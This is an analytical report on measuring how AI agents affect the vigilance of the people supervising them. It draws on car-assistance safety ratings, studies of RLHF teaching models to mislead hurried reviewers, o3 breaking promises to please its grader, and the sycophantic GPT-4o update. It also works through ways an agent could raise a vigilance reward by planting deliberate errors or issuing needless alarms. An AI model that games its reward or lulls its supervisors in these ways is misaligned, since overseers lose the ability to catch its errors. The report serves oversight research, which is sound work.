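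Nobody knows in advance how many errors the later work will contain, so an evaluator should publish the difference in catch rates on a common test, measured straight after the trial and at each retest. Readers can then combine it with the number of errors they expect in their own work. The later errors may come from another company's agent, whose developer would otherwise take the blame for them.

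The possibility of such a change is a good reason to combine the error count with a minimum catch rate. C looks safest while it makes only two errors in 1,000 actions, but if an update or a new task raised that number to 20, all 20 would take effect. A firm that could tolerate ten uncaught errors in that situation should require a catch rate of at least 50% now. The drawback is that the supervisor must do some checking that C's present error rate doesn't justify.

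### Severity and the supervisor's time

Counting errors treats a misspelt label and a deleted database as equal, and it ignores the supervisor's time. The total cost takes account of both:

total cost = Σ *e*ₖ(1 − *h*ₖ)*L*ₖ + *T*

Here *k* is the level of severity, *L*ₖ is the loss per uncaught error at that level, and *T* is the time spent checking and repairing the agent's work. Suppose a minor error costs 100 minutes of staff time and a severe one 1,000. For the same 1,000 actions, A's supervisor spends 1,500 minutes on checking and repairs, and B's spends 300:

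| Agent | Severe errors that take effect | Loss from uncaught errors | Supervisor's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 800 minutes | 1,500 minutes | 2,300 minutes |
| B | 0 | 850 minutes | 300 minutes | 1,150 minutes |
| B | 1 | 1,750 minutes | 300 minutes | 2,050 minutes |
| B | 2 | 2,650 minutes | 300 minutes | 2,950 minutes |

B saves the supervisor 20 hours, so it can be the better choice even though slightly more errors take effect, but not if two of those errors are severe. The comparison therefore depends on the number of severe errors, which is the hardest figure to estimate because they are rare. For losses that no amount of staff time can repair, such as the exposure of patients' records, a firm should set a minimum catch rate instead of weighing them against time saved.

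Counting the supervisor's time also keeps the evaluation from overrating D. If each repair takes 20 minutes, D's supervisor spends nearly 32 hours repairing the 95 errors they catch, while A's supervisor spends four hours repairing 12.

### Attention demand in robotics

Robotics researchers faced a similar question when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Donmez, Pina and Cummings describe four measures that Olsen and Goodrich proposed for this purpose. Task efficiency is how well the robot does its work, and interaction effort is how much effort the operator needs to direct it. Neglect tolerance is how long the robot can work without attention before its performance drops too far. Robot attention demand is the share of the operator's time the robot takes up.

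Suppose an agent needs five minutes of direction and can then work alone for 20. It takes up five of every 25 minutes of its supervisor's time, an attention demand of 20%, so one person could in principle run five such agents. If a new version can work alone for 45 minutes, the demand falls to 10% and the same person could run ten.

Donmez and colleagues object that these measures describe the robot and leave out the operator's performance, although human cognitive limits are often the main bottleneck. A person who runs ten agents has to remember what each was doing and notice when one has gone wrong. If the agents seldom need direction, the operator may lose track of them, and the next five-minute interaction may no longer be enough. An evaluator who measured only attention demand would count the longer gaps as an improvement and miss this drawback.

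Later researchers added measures of the human operator. Steinfeld and colleagues proposed assessing operators' workload, their awareness of the situation and how accurately they understand the machine. Pina and colleagues separated what operators do, such as how they divide their attention, from conditions that influence it, such as fatigue. This distinction helps explain why a supervisor's catch rate has fallen, which matters because a tired supervisor needs different help from one who misunderstands the agent.

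Operators' ratings of their own awareness may not all measure the same thing. Donmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes in which about half of the participants rated their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the rest by how much they thought they had overlooked.

### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Tests of assisted-driving systems are the closest working precedent for evaluating a machine's performance together with its effect on the person supervising it. These systems control a car's speed and keep it in its lane, while the driver remains responsible. Euro NCAP, a European safety-testing organisation, has assessed them since 2018.

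Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car can earn 100 points for Vehicle Assistance, which covers speed control, following other vehicles and steering. It can earn another 100 for Driver Engagement, with 25 points each for accurate consumer information, clear displays of the system's status, monitoring the driver, and letting the driver steer without a struggle.

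The lower of the two scores becomes the car's Assistance Competence. Testers then add up to 100 points for Safety Backup, which covers what happens when a sensor is blocked, the driver falls asleep or a collision is imminent:

total = the lower of (Driver Engagement, Vehicle Assistance) + Safety Backup

A total of 160 earns the grade Very Good, 140 earns Good, 120 Moderate and 100 Entry.

Cars earn Driver Engagement points for specific design choices. A system with "assist" in its name earns ten points, while one with "auto" or "pilot" earns none. In one test, testers driving at 72 km/h steer as if around a pothole and measure how much harder the wheel is to turn with the assistance on. Cars also earn points for warning drivers who look away or use a phone, and can earn a bonus for disabling the system for the rest of the journey after three such lapses within 30 minutes.

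Counting only the lower score greatly reduced the car's total in Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025). The Model S earned 96.1 points for Vehicle Assistance but only 30.9 for Driver Engagement. It had a cabin camera but didn't use it to monitor the driver, and its steering resisted the driver and then switched off. With about 95 points for Safety Backup, its total was about 126, enough for a Moderate rating. If the testers had ignored Driver Engagement, the total would have been about 191, well above the threshold for Very Good.

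Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives the results for nine cars:

| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85% | 92% | Very Good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83% | 89% | Very Good |
| Renault 5 | 73% | 92% | Very Good |
| Kia EV3 | 74% | 88% | Very Good |
| XPENG G9 | 71% | 71% | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62% | 79% | Good |
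| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65% | 62% | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30% | 94% | Moderate |

The Tesla got the same grade as the Volvo with less than half the Assistance Competence, because the grade adds in the Safety Backup score, which can make up for poor engagement. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* deliberately puts unbalanced cars with a good backup in the Moderate category. This is fair because automatic braking can prevent a crash that an inattentive driver would have caused. The counterpart for agents is software that blocks harmful commands, and the formula for total cost already includes its benefit if the evaluator leaves out the errors it stops.

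Comparing the two scores requires judgement as well as a formula. Euro NCAP scores both out of 100, but a shared scale doesn't show that 60 points of engagement are enough for 60 points of assistance. An evaluator comparing a catch rate with a task score would face the same problem.

Under the 2026 rules, a car that offers assisted driving must now earn at least half of the points in each of two areas, driver monitoring and cooperative steering. Otherwise it gets no points for driver monitoring in Euro NCAP's main star rating, even if the assisted-driving system is an optional extra. The Model S would have missed both minimums with its 2025 scores of 5 out of 20 for monitoring and 1 out of 25 for cooperative steering. The penalty could lower a car's rating by a star, because Euro NCAP also requires a minimum score in each stage of the star rating. The assisted-driving grade remains separate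 from the stars.

### How IIHS rates safeguards

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American organisation involved in the month-long driving trial, doesn't combine the two kinds of score. It rates only the safeguards, so a car can't compensate for weak ones by driving well. The requirements in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) include:

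- **Monitoring.** The system should detect when the driver looks away or has no hand ready to take the wheel. In one test of hands-free systems, the driver holds a foam block the size of a phone.
- **Reminders.** Two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, should begin within ten seconds. A third kind, or an emergency slowdown, should follow before 20 seconds.
- **Emergencies.** If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the system during that drive.
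- **Involvement.** The driver should start or confirm every lane change, and steering by hand within the lane shouldn't switch the assistance off.
- **Safety features.** The system shouldn't work with seat belts unfastened or automatic emergency braking off.

IIHS tested 14 systems and rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The best, Lexus Teammate, began its alerts four seconds after the driver looked away and an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. General Motors' Super Cruise, tested in the GMC Sierra, met all the requirements for reminders, emergencies and safety features, but it changed lanes without the driver's input and switched off lane centring when the driver steered. It was rated only marginal, which suggests that strength in several categories doesn't make up for weakness in another.

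### Whether the ratings changed anything

The evidence that these ratings changed products is mixed. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018) criticised the name Autopilot and warned that drivers could rely on the system too much. Seven years later, Euro NCAP's testers repeated both criticisms.

According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026), Tesla has since renamed a different product, Full Self-Driving, as Tesla Assisted Driving across Europe. The new name would earn all ten of Euro NCAP's points for naming, but IBTimes UK attributes the change to pressure from regulators. Tesla had a strong reason to satisfy them because EU countries may soon vote on the system, possibly on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

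There are some signs of progress at BMW. In the ratings IIHS published in 2024, BMW's system didn't react when testers covered its camera or the driver's face. In July 2026, Euro NCAP's *BMW iX3* (2026) reported that the new model's driver monitoring scored well for both distraction and impairment. The cars and tests were different, so these results can't establish how much BMW improved or whether the ratings were the reason.

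Carmakers can do well on a demanding new test. IIHS found that more than 70% of the 2025 models it evaluated earned acceptable or good ratings in its updated test of front crash prevention, although that year's awards didn't require those ratings. Among 2026 models, the share was above 77%. But unlike better braking, more frequent warnings might irritate an attentive driver. Carmakers also have less to gain from better safeguards for partial automation. The basic award depends on crash tests, headlights and preventing collisions with pedestrians, not on these safeguards, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

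We can't tell from the scores whether the ratings made drivers more attentive, because both organisations test the car's features and the timing of its warnings, not how many hazards ordinary drivers notice. A car that warns drivers after they look away for four seconds may keep them watching the road, or it may teach them to glance up every three seconds. Euro NCAP does let manufacturers submit other methods of keeping drivers engaged, with evidence that they work, which could include experiments with real drivers.

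Insurance claims are also inconclusive. IIHS found no statistically significant further reduction in claims from partial automation in BMW or Nissan cars, but the claims data didn't show whether the system was on during a crash. Claims data also can't isolate the effect of a safeguard. To do that, researchers would have to assign drivers at random to cars that differ only in their safeguards, then measure how often the drivers notice a hazard the car has missed.

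## What happens when agents are trained on the measure

Developers already train many models partly on people's approval, so an agent may be rewarded for having an inattentive supervisor even if nobody measures vigilance. Rewarding vigilance directly gives the agent other ways to raise its score without improving supervision, although it seems the natural correction.

### How approval can reward inattention

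In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could undermine supervision. If a developer trains an agent on a tired supervisor's hasty approvals, the agent's next version writes summaries and plans that invite less scrutiny, and the supervisor's approvals of those then shape the following version. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval but wants correct work that someone has scrutinised.

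Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 changes right. An alert supervisor who catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones will approve 76. When tired, the same supervisor catches 40% and wrongly rejects 3%, and so approves about 90. The agent appears to have improved by 14 points, but it still gets only 80 changes right.

The tired supervisor also weakens the reward for good work. Correcting a faulty change raises its chance of approval from 20% to 90% with the alert supervisor, but only from 60% to 97% with the tired one. This gain, which equals the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, falls from 70 percentage points to 37.

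The full loop is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues report no deployed agent that has gone through it. They suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. That pattern could also appear because people leave easy work until the end of the day. A developer could rule this out by giving an agent the same task after two histories, one full of careful questions and the other of instant approvals, and comparing the summaries it writes.

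### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of this sort in a product was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

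The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company also changed how the model used memory and recent data, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. User approval had served both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked, so the user trial was poorly suited to revealing flaws in that reward.

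In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users eventually tire of flattery, but it would do less for supervision, because a supervisor can stay satisfied for months with an agent whose errors they never notice. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which addresses the problem more directly.

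### Learning to pass a hurried review

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human judgement makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the work came from the model before or after training.

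For the passages, the reward came from a reward model, a program trained to imitate human ratings. Wen and colleagues tried one based on general chatbot ratings and one based on judgements of similar answers. In the table, the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that people did not accept:

| Task | Rise in approval | Catch rate before and after training | Mistaken judgements before and after |
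|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general ratings | 9.4 points | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Passages, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The programs written after training were harder to judge, with more tangled code that often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and ran slightly more tests, so a common test of vigilance might have shown no change in them.

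This happened because Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. They chose this reward because the students typically relied on two or three simple tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

Later work casts doubt on the passage results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so drastically that, in 86–88% of examples, the model being trained no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it has little to learn except how to sound convincing.

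The critics repaired the version that used general ratings by restoring the passages, switching to a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the original result. The critics did not repeat the tests with people.

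*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from one reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. This is a weak defence of the experiment as a picture of ordinary RLHF, but that reward model does resemble a supervisor who approves work after reading only the summary. Even then, a real agent can usually read the material its supervisor skips.

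The programming result is more relevant to coding agents and has held up better. The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training, but ten is too few to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### Models that side with their grader

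An automated grader can also lead a model away from what its developer wants. This is hard to detect when the grader's criteria match the developer's intentions, because a model following either one behaves the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore made the grader's criteria differ from the developer's intentions.

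The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete the coding task:

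| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a task where the model could falsify reports. They also tested harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code, across 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions also matched the grader's preference more often in these evaluations, although the increase was smaller and less certain in some of them. Since none of these versions had received safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used.

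The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when the evaluator rewarded honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy to that evaluator. A similar agent might learn to write candid reports when it expects a test of its supervisor's vigilance, and reassuring ones otherwise. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change what a model believes the grader rewards. If so, adding vigilance to the reward could teach an agent to recognise vigilance tests.

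### Rewarding a vigilant supervisor

Suppose a developer nevertheless makes vigilance part of the reward. If *T* is the share of tasks the agent gets right and *V* is its supervisor's catch rate, a simple reward would be:

*R* = *T* + 0.5*V*

An agent completes 50 tasks and gets four wrong, and its supervisor catches two of those errors. Now suppose it deliberately puts an obvious typing error into a fifth task:

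| | Tasks right | Errors caught | *T* | *V* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the deliberate error | 46 of 50 | 2 of 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| With the deliberate error | 45 of 50 | 3 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The error lowers the task score by 0.02 but raises *V* by 0.10, which adds 0.05 to the agent's total score, so the agent gains 0.03 overall. The supervisor has still missed the same two errors and is no more vigilant than before.

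Reducing the weight on *V* below 0.2 would make this particular error lower the agent's total score. But an error that took only 0.005 off the rest of the score and had the same effect on *V* would still raise the total at any weight above 0.05. A very small weight would also give the agent little reason to make real improvements, such as writing clearer summaries.

Evaluators would do better to calculate *V* only from errors they plant, so that the agent's own typing error can't count as a catch. The error might still make the supervisor more vigilant for a while, as visible failures seemed to do in *Looks Fine to Me*. That extra vigilance could be real and might even prevent more harm than the typing error caused. But the firm would then depend on an agent that makes mistakes on purpose. The firm could get the same benefit by planting errors itself.

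An agent can also raise *V* by giving needless warnings. For example, an agent that makes 20 errors in 100 changes might start marking every change as risky. If this made its supervisor more suspicious, the catch rate might rise from 60% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The supervisor would then stop four more faulty changes but also reject 16 more sound ones. If *T* measures the work before review, the agent's reward would rise by 0.10, and the extra rejections of sound work would not lower it. Penalising false alarms would remove much of this gain.

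The warnings may not work for long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of approval fatigue, the safest policy is to ask a person about fewer of an agent's actions than would be possible.

Alarming language could have the same pattern. A supervisor told that a routine change "could expose every customer's data" might read carefully on the first day but ignore such messages by the second week. A reward calculated from one-hour sessions would count the initial alertness but not the later indifference. Longer sessions would help, but each training signal would take longer and cost more to collect.

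### Removing the incentive to influence people

A developer could try to remove any reward for influencing the supervisor, instead of rewarding the right influence. Researchers have studied this mainly in recommender systems, which choose articles or videos for users and can change what they like.

A recommender can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive to change users "hidden" if the learning method doesn't lead the system to act on it. They showed that a small change in the method can make the system start acting on such an incentive.

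In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a program predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so zero was the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, which reduced later errors. Ordinary training led the program to guess zero. The researchers then trained several programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs selected this way could learn to make the worse guess now to make later predictions easier.

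The same could happen with agents. An agent rewarded separately for each task gains nothing from making its supervisor careless on later tasks. But if the developer keeps whichever version gets the most approvals over a week, a version that makes supervisors careless has an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from changes it has caused. Rotation worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated recommender. A developer could similarly send each piece of an agent's work to a randomly chosen reviewer, but this wouldn't stop a summary from misleading whoever reads it, and it would fail if the same agent had already made all the reviewers less watchful.

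*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that choosing a recommender also means choosing its effects on users, so designers should estimate those effects before release. The paper's method uses records of past interactions to predict how a new system would change users' preferences. It then penalises changes that depart from "safe shifts", such as those that random recommendations would cause.

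In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 when they judged its choices by users' original preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, but the score on original preferences rose to 6.21. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the environment so that a recommender would benefit from changing them.

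To apply this to supervision, a developer would need to predict how an agent's behaviour would affect vigilance and decide what change is acceptable. Recommenders produce vast records of what people click. Supervisors' many approvals are less informative, because approving a sound change reveals almost nothing about vigilance, so the developer would need to plant many errors. Training an agent against an inaccurate model of supervisors could also reward behaviour that looks harmless in the model but isn't.

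### Excluding one path from the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to remove the incentive without defining the ideal state of a person's mind. They begin with a causal diagram, whose arrows show what influences what. For a supervised agent, one path runs from the agent's action to the quality of its work and then to the supervisor's approval, which is the reward. Another runs from the action to the supervisor's vigilance and then to approval.

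*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains how to recognise an incentive to control something in such a diagram. The agent has an incentive to control the supervisor's vigilance if setting it separately from everything else would affect the reward. Here it would, because a less vigilant supervisor approves more faulty work.

Farquhar and colleagues would calculate the reward as if the action had no effect on vigilance. For example, suppose a supervisor has an 80% chance of catching a fault after reading a plain summary of the change, but only a 40% chance after reading a reassuring one. Ordinary training on approval favours the reassuring summary, because it raises the chance of approval from 20% to 60%. The adjusted calculation uses the 80% catch rate for both summaries, so the reassuring one brings no extra reward. Correcting the fault still raises the chance of approval, so the agent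 keeps its incentive to do good work.

In one example, an agent earns 10 points for taking a short path and one point for taking a long one. A person is blocking the short path, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

A supervisor's vigilance is harder to observe than a person's position on a path. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that mental states are hard to measure and that it is unclear how to draw the diagram in real settings. Except for effects within a single step, experiments can't identify the influence along one path in the diagram, so a developer would need a simulation or further assumptions. The diagram matters because the reassuring summary might make the supervisor less vigilant in general, or it might only hide this particular fault.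 If the developer excludes only general vigilance from the reward, the agent can still gain by hiding faults.

The three approaches require different knowledge about people:

| Approach | How it changes training | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Rotates learners so that they don't benefit from changes they cause | Whether the reviewers are unaffected by one another's sessions |
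| Carroll and colleagues | Penalises predicted changes in people | How people change, how this affects their choices, and which changes are safe |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Calculates the reward as if the agent had not influenced a chosen state | Which paths lead to approval, and what the supervisor would have done without that influence |

Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an agent's incentive to change people is also different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. An agent rewarded for keeping its supervisor's habits constant might withhold evidence that it has become more reliable, since that evidence would justify less checking.

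None of this would guarantee a vigilant supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if side effects on the person are unlikely to be harmful when nothing rewards the agent for causing them. In their recommender simulation, even random recommendations changed users' preferences. Vigilance is probably just as easy to change unintentionally. Nothing rewarded the computer in the 1993 cockpit experiment for making people complacent, yet they stopped watching the gauges. Excluding vigilance from the reward could keep an agent from learning to lull its supervisor, but the firm would still need to test whether the supervisor was catching errors.

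### Keeping the measure out of training

The simplest precaution is to use the vigilance score for evaluation and never as a reward. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of a supervisor's attention are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Keeping the score out of training reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because developers also use evaluations to choose which version to release or build on.

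Choosing the version with the highest score is a weak form of training on the score. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured catch rate by five points, the top version will appear about eight points better than it is. Retesting it with new supervisors and new errors would remove this advantage. But a version that happened to keep people alert during the trial by writing alarming summaries could win the first comparison and do well in the retest too. Training selects for high scores far more strongly than a few such choices a year. Still, repeated selection was enough to expose the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests, and OpenAI released its sycophantic model after a single favourable trial with users.

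An outside evaluator makes it harder to tune an agent to the test, because the evaluator can keep the planted errors secret and give the developer only the overall result. The developer can still learn something from that result, especially by submitting twenty versions and keeping the best, so the evaluator should limit the number of attempts.

Varying the errors, tasks and session lengths helps against narrow tricks. An evaluator can also hold back some errors, and a version of the agent that does much better on the familiar errors than on the held-back ones has probably been tuned to the test. But varied tests may not expose an agent that has learned to recognise when it is being graded. To catch this, the evaluator could plant errors in ordinary work after the agent has finished writing, when it can no longer change its behaviour.

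Developers will probably continue to train on approvals, since these are easy to collect in large numbers. Mitchell and colleagues would allow this only if the developer audits the approvals against independent measures of how well people are supervising. A developer could give less weight to approvals from people who miss most of the planted errors. But if the agent's own behaviour affected those weights, the supervisor's vigilance would become part of its reward again. The developer should therefore base the weights on how well each supervisor reviews another agent's work. Where later tests can establish whether the work was correct, rewarding correctness directly is safer.

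## Who should answer for the supervisor's attention

If a trial shows that supervisors catch fewer errors after two weeks with an agent, somebody has to act on the result. The developer could change the agent, or the employer could give each supervisor fewer agents to watch. Some people would instead drop the approvals that wear supervisors down and let software do the checking. Others expect agents to do what people want so reliably that nobody will need to supervise them.

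### The developer

The developer decides how fast an agent works, when it asks for permission and how it words its reports. Most customers can't change these choices, which could make supervisors careless at every firm that buys the agent.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites an engineer in Anthropic's study of its own workforce who complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious matters in the same tone, like one child who wants a juice box opened and another who is bleeding. Hochstein connects this to a paper from more than twenty years ago, in which Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that an automated system can work well with people only if it has a model of what they are doing and what they believe. Without that model, an agent has little basis for deciding which requests are worth an interruption.

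Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, of which two matter, and its supervisor has time to read 20 carefully. If all the requests look alike, the supervisor has a 20% chance of reading each important one. If the agent marked ten requests as urgent, including those two, the supervisor could read all ten carefully and have time to spare. The developer could make sure both are read by changing the agent in this way, but the employer could do so only by finding more time for reading.

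The developer can reply that it doesn't know how its customers work. In the 1993 cockpit experiment, people neglected the gauges only when they had other tasks, so an agent that seems harmless in a developer's trial might make supervisors less vigilant at a firm where everyone runs six agents. This is a good reason not to blame the developer for every missed error. But the developer could test the agent at several workloads and publish the results, as Euro NCAP grades a car's driver monitoring without knowing who will drive it.

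Developers describe their tests of new models in documents called system cards, which would be a natural place to publish vigilance scores. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported how often the model's replies were sycophantic. A buyer would also need to know whether supervisors who read such replies catch fewer errors. Anthropic measured how often people stopped dangerous commands, but it didn't compare agents.

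### The employer

The employer decides how many agents each person supervises, how long they work without a break, and whether they gain anything by stopping a bad change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should approve an agent's work if they benefit from its approval. They would also remove targets that reward volume. A programmer whose bonus depends on the number of finished changes loses money by rejecting a change, however clearly the agent has explained it.

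Workload also affects how people check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked the marks an AI had given to students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and contact with other overseers, both of which an employer could provide. They also wanted to know how the AI made its decisions, and providing that information would depend mostly on the developer.

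In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

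Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher had a quick way to check the labels, which was to plot the left and right legs and see whether they alternated, as they should. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label can be off by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs on the plot still alternate, so this check would miss the error.

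Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the supervisor can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps as well as its results.
- **Control:** the supervisor can direct the agent, for example by limiting which data and tools it uses.
- **Intervention:** the supervisor can stop or correct the agent in time.

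Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button would not have helped in the first fly task, because someone who saw only the result would have had no reason to press it.

The laboratory's researchers had the time and expertise to examine the agent's method because testing agents was their project. Other employers would have to provide both deliberately. Passi and Singh want them to schedule time for oversight, train people for it, and specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo its work. Otherwise, supervisors risk becoming "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause.

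But an employer can't make an agent's work easy to follow just by giving the supervisor more time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. The employer could pay for that half-hour, but the developer could let the supervisor click on part of the answer to see the steps that produced it.

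Passi and Singh therefore hold developers and employers jointly responsible. Their fieldwork gives no catch rates, and people who test agents for research probably look harder than people who just want the result. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement between the two works is not independent support. Still, the fly examples show why a person needs both time and a usable record of the agent's work.

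Employers may also have too little reason to train future supervisors. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions and that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise judgement and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start as junior ones. A firm can save money by hiring people whom other firms have trained, but if every firm did this, fewer people would learn to recognise a faulty change.

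### When either could have prevented the loss

It is tempting to settle the dispute by calculating what share of the lost vigilance each side caused, but often there is no such share. Imagine that a firm randomly assigns supervisors to one of two agents and to a light or heavy workload, then gives them all the same test:

| | One agent at a time | Four agents at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% of errors caught | 60% |
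| Agent B | 65% | 35% |

Supervisors who run four copies of agent B catch 35 points fewer than those who run one copy of agent A. Replacing B with A would recover 25 points, and reducing the workload would recover 30. These add up to more than 35 because B does most of its damage when supervisors are busy. Each side could therefore truthfully say the other could have prevented most of the harm.

A practical arrangement would be for the developer to report the agent's effect on supervisors' vigilance at several workloads, and for the employer to stay within the workloads at which supervisors did well. Crane makers and building sites already divide responsibility this way, with the maker stating a maximum load and the site manager keeping below it. If the developer had tested only one agent at a time, an employer who assigned a supervisor four would be responsible for finding out the effect.

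### Replacing routine approval

Anthropic responded to inattentive approval by no longer asking users to approve most actions. It argued in August 2026 that permission prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. It made an automated mode the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps on several plans.

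The best evidence for the change is the trial in which the software blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Adding a person's review to the software's would have helped very little. The software let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using both checks would have interrupted people constantly and raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

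Anthropic's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, though, and the comparison is also distorted if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

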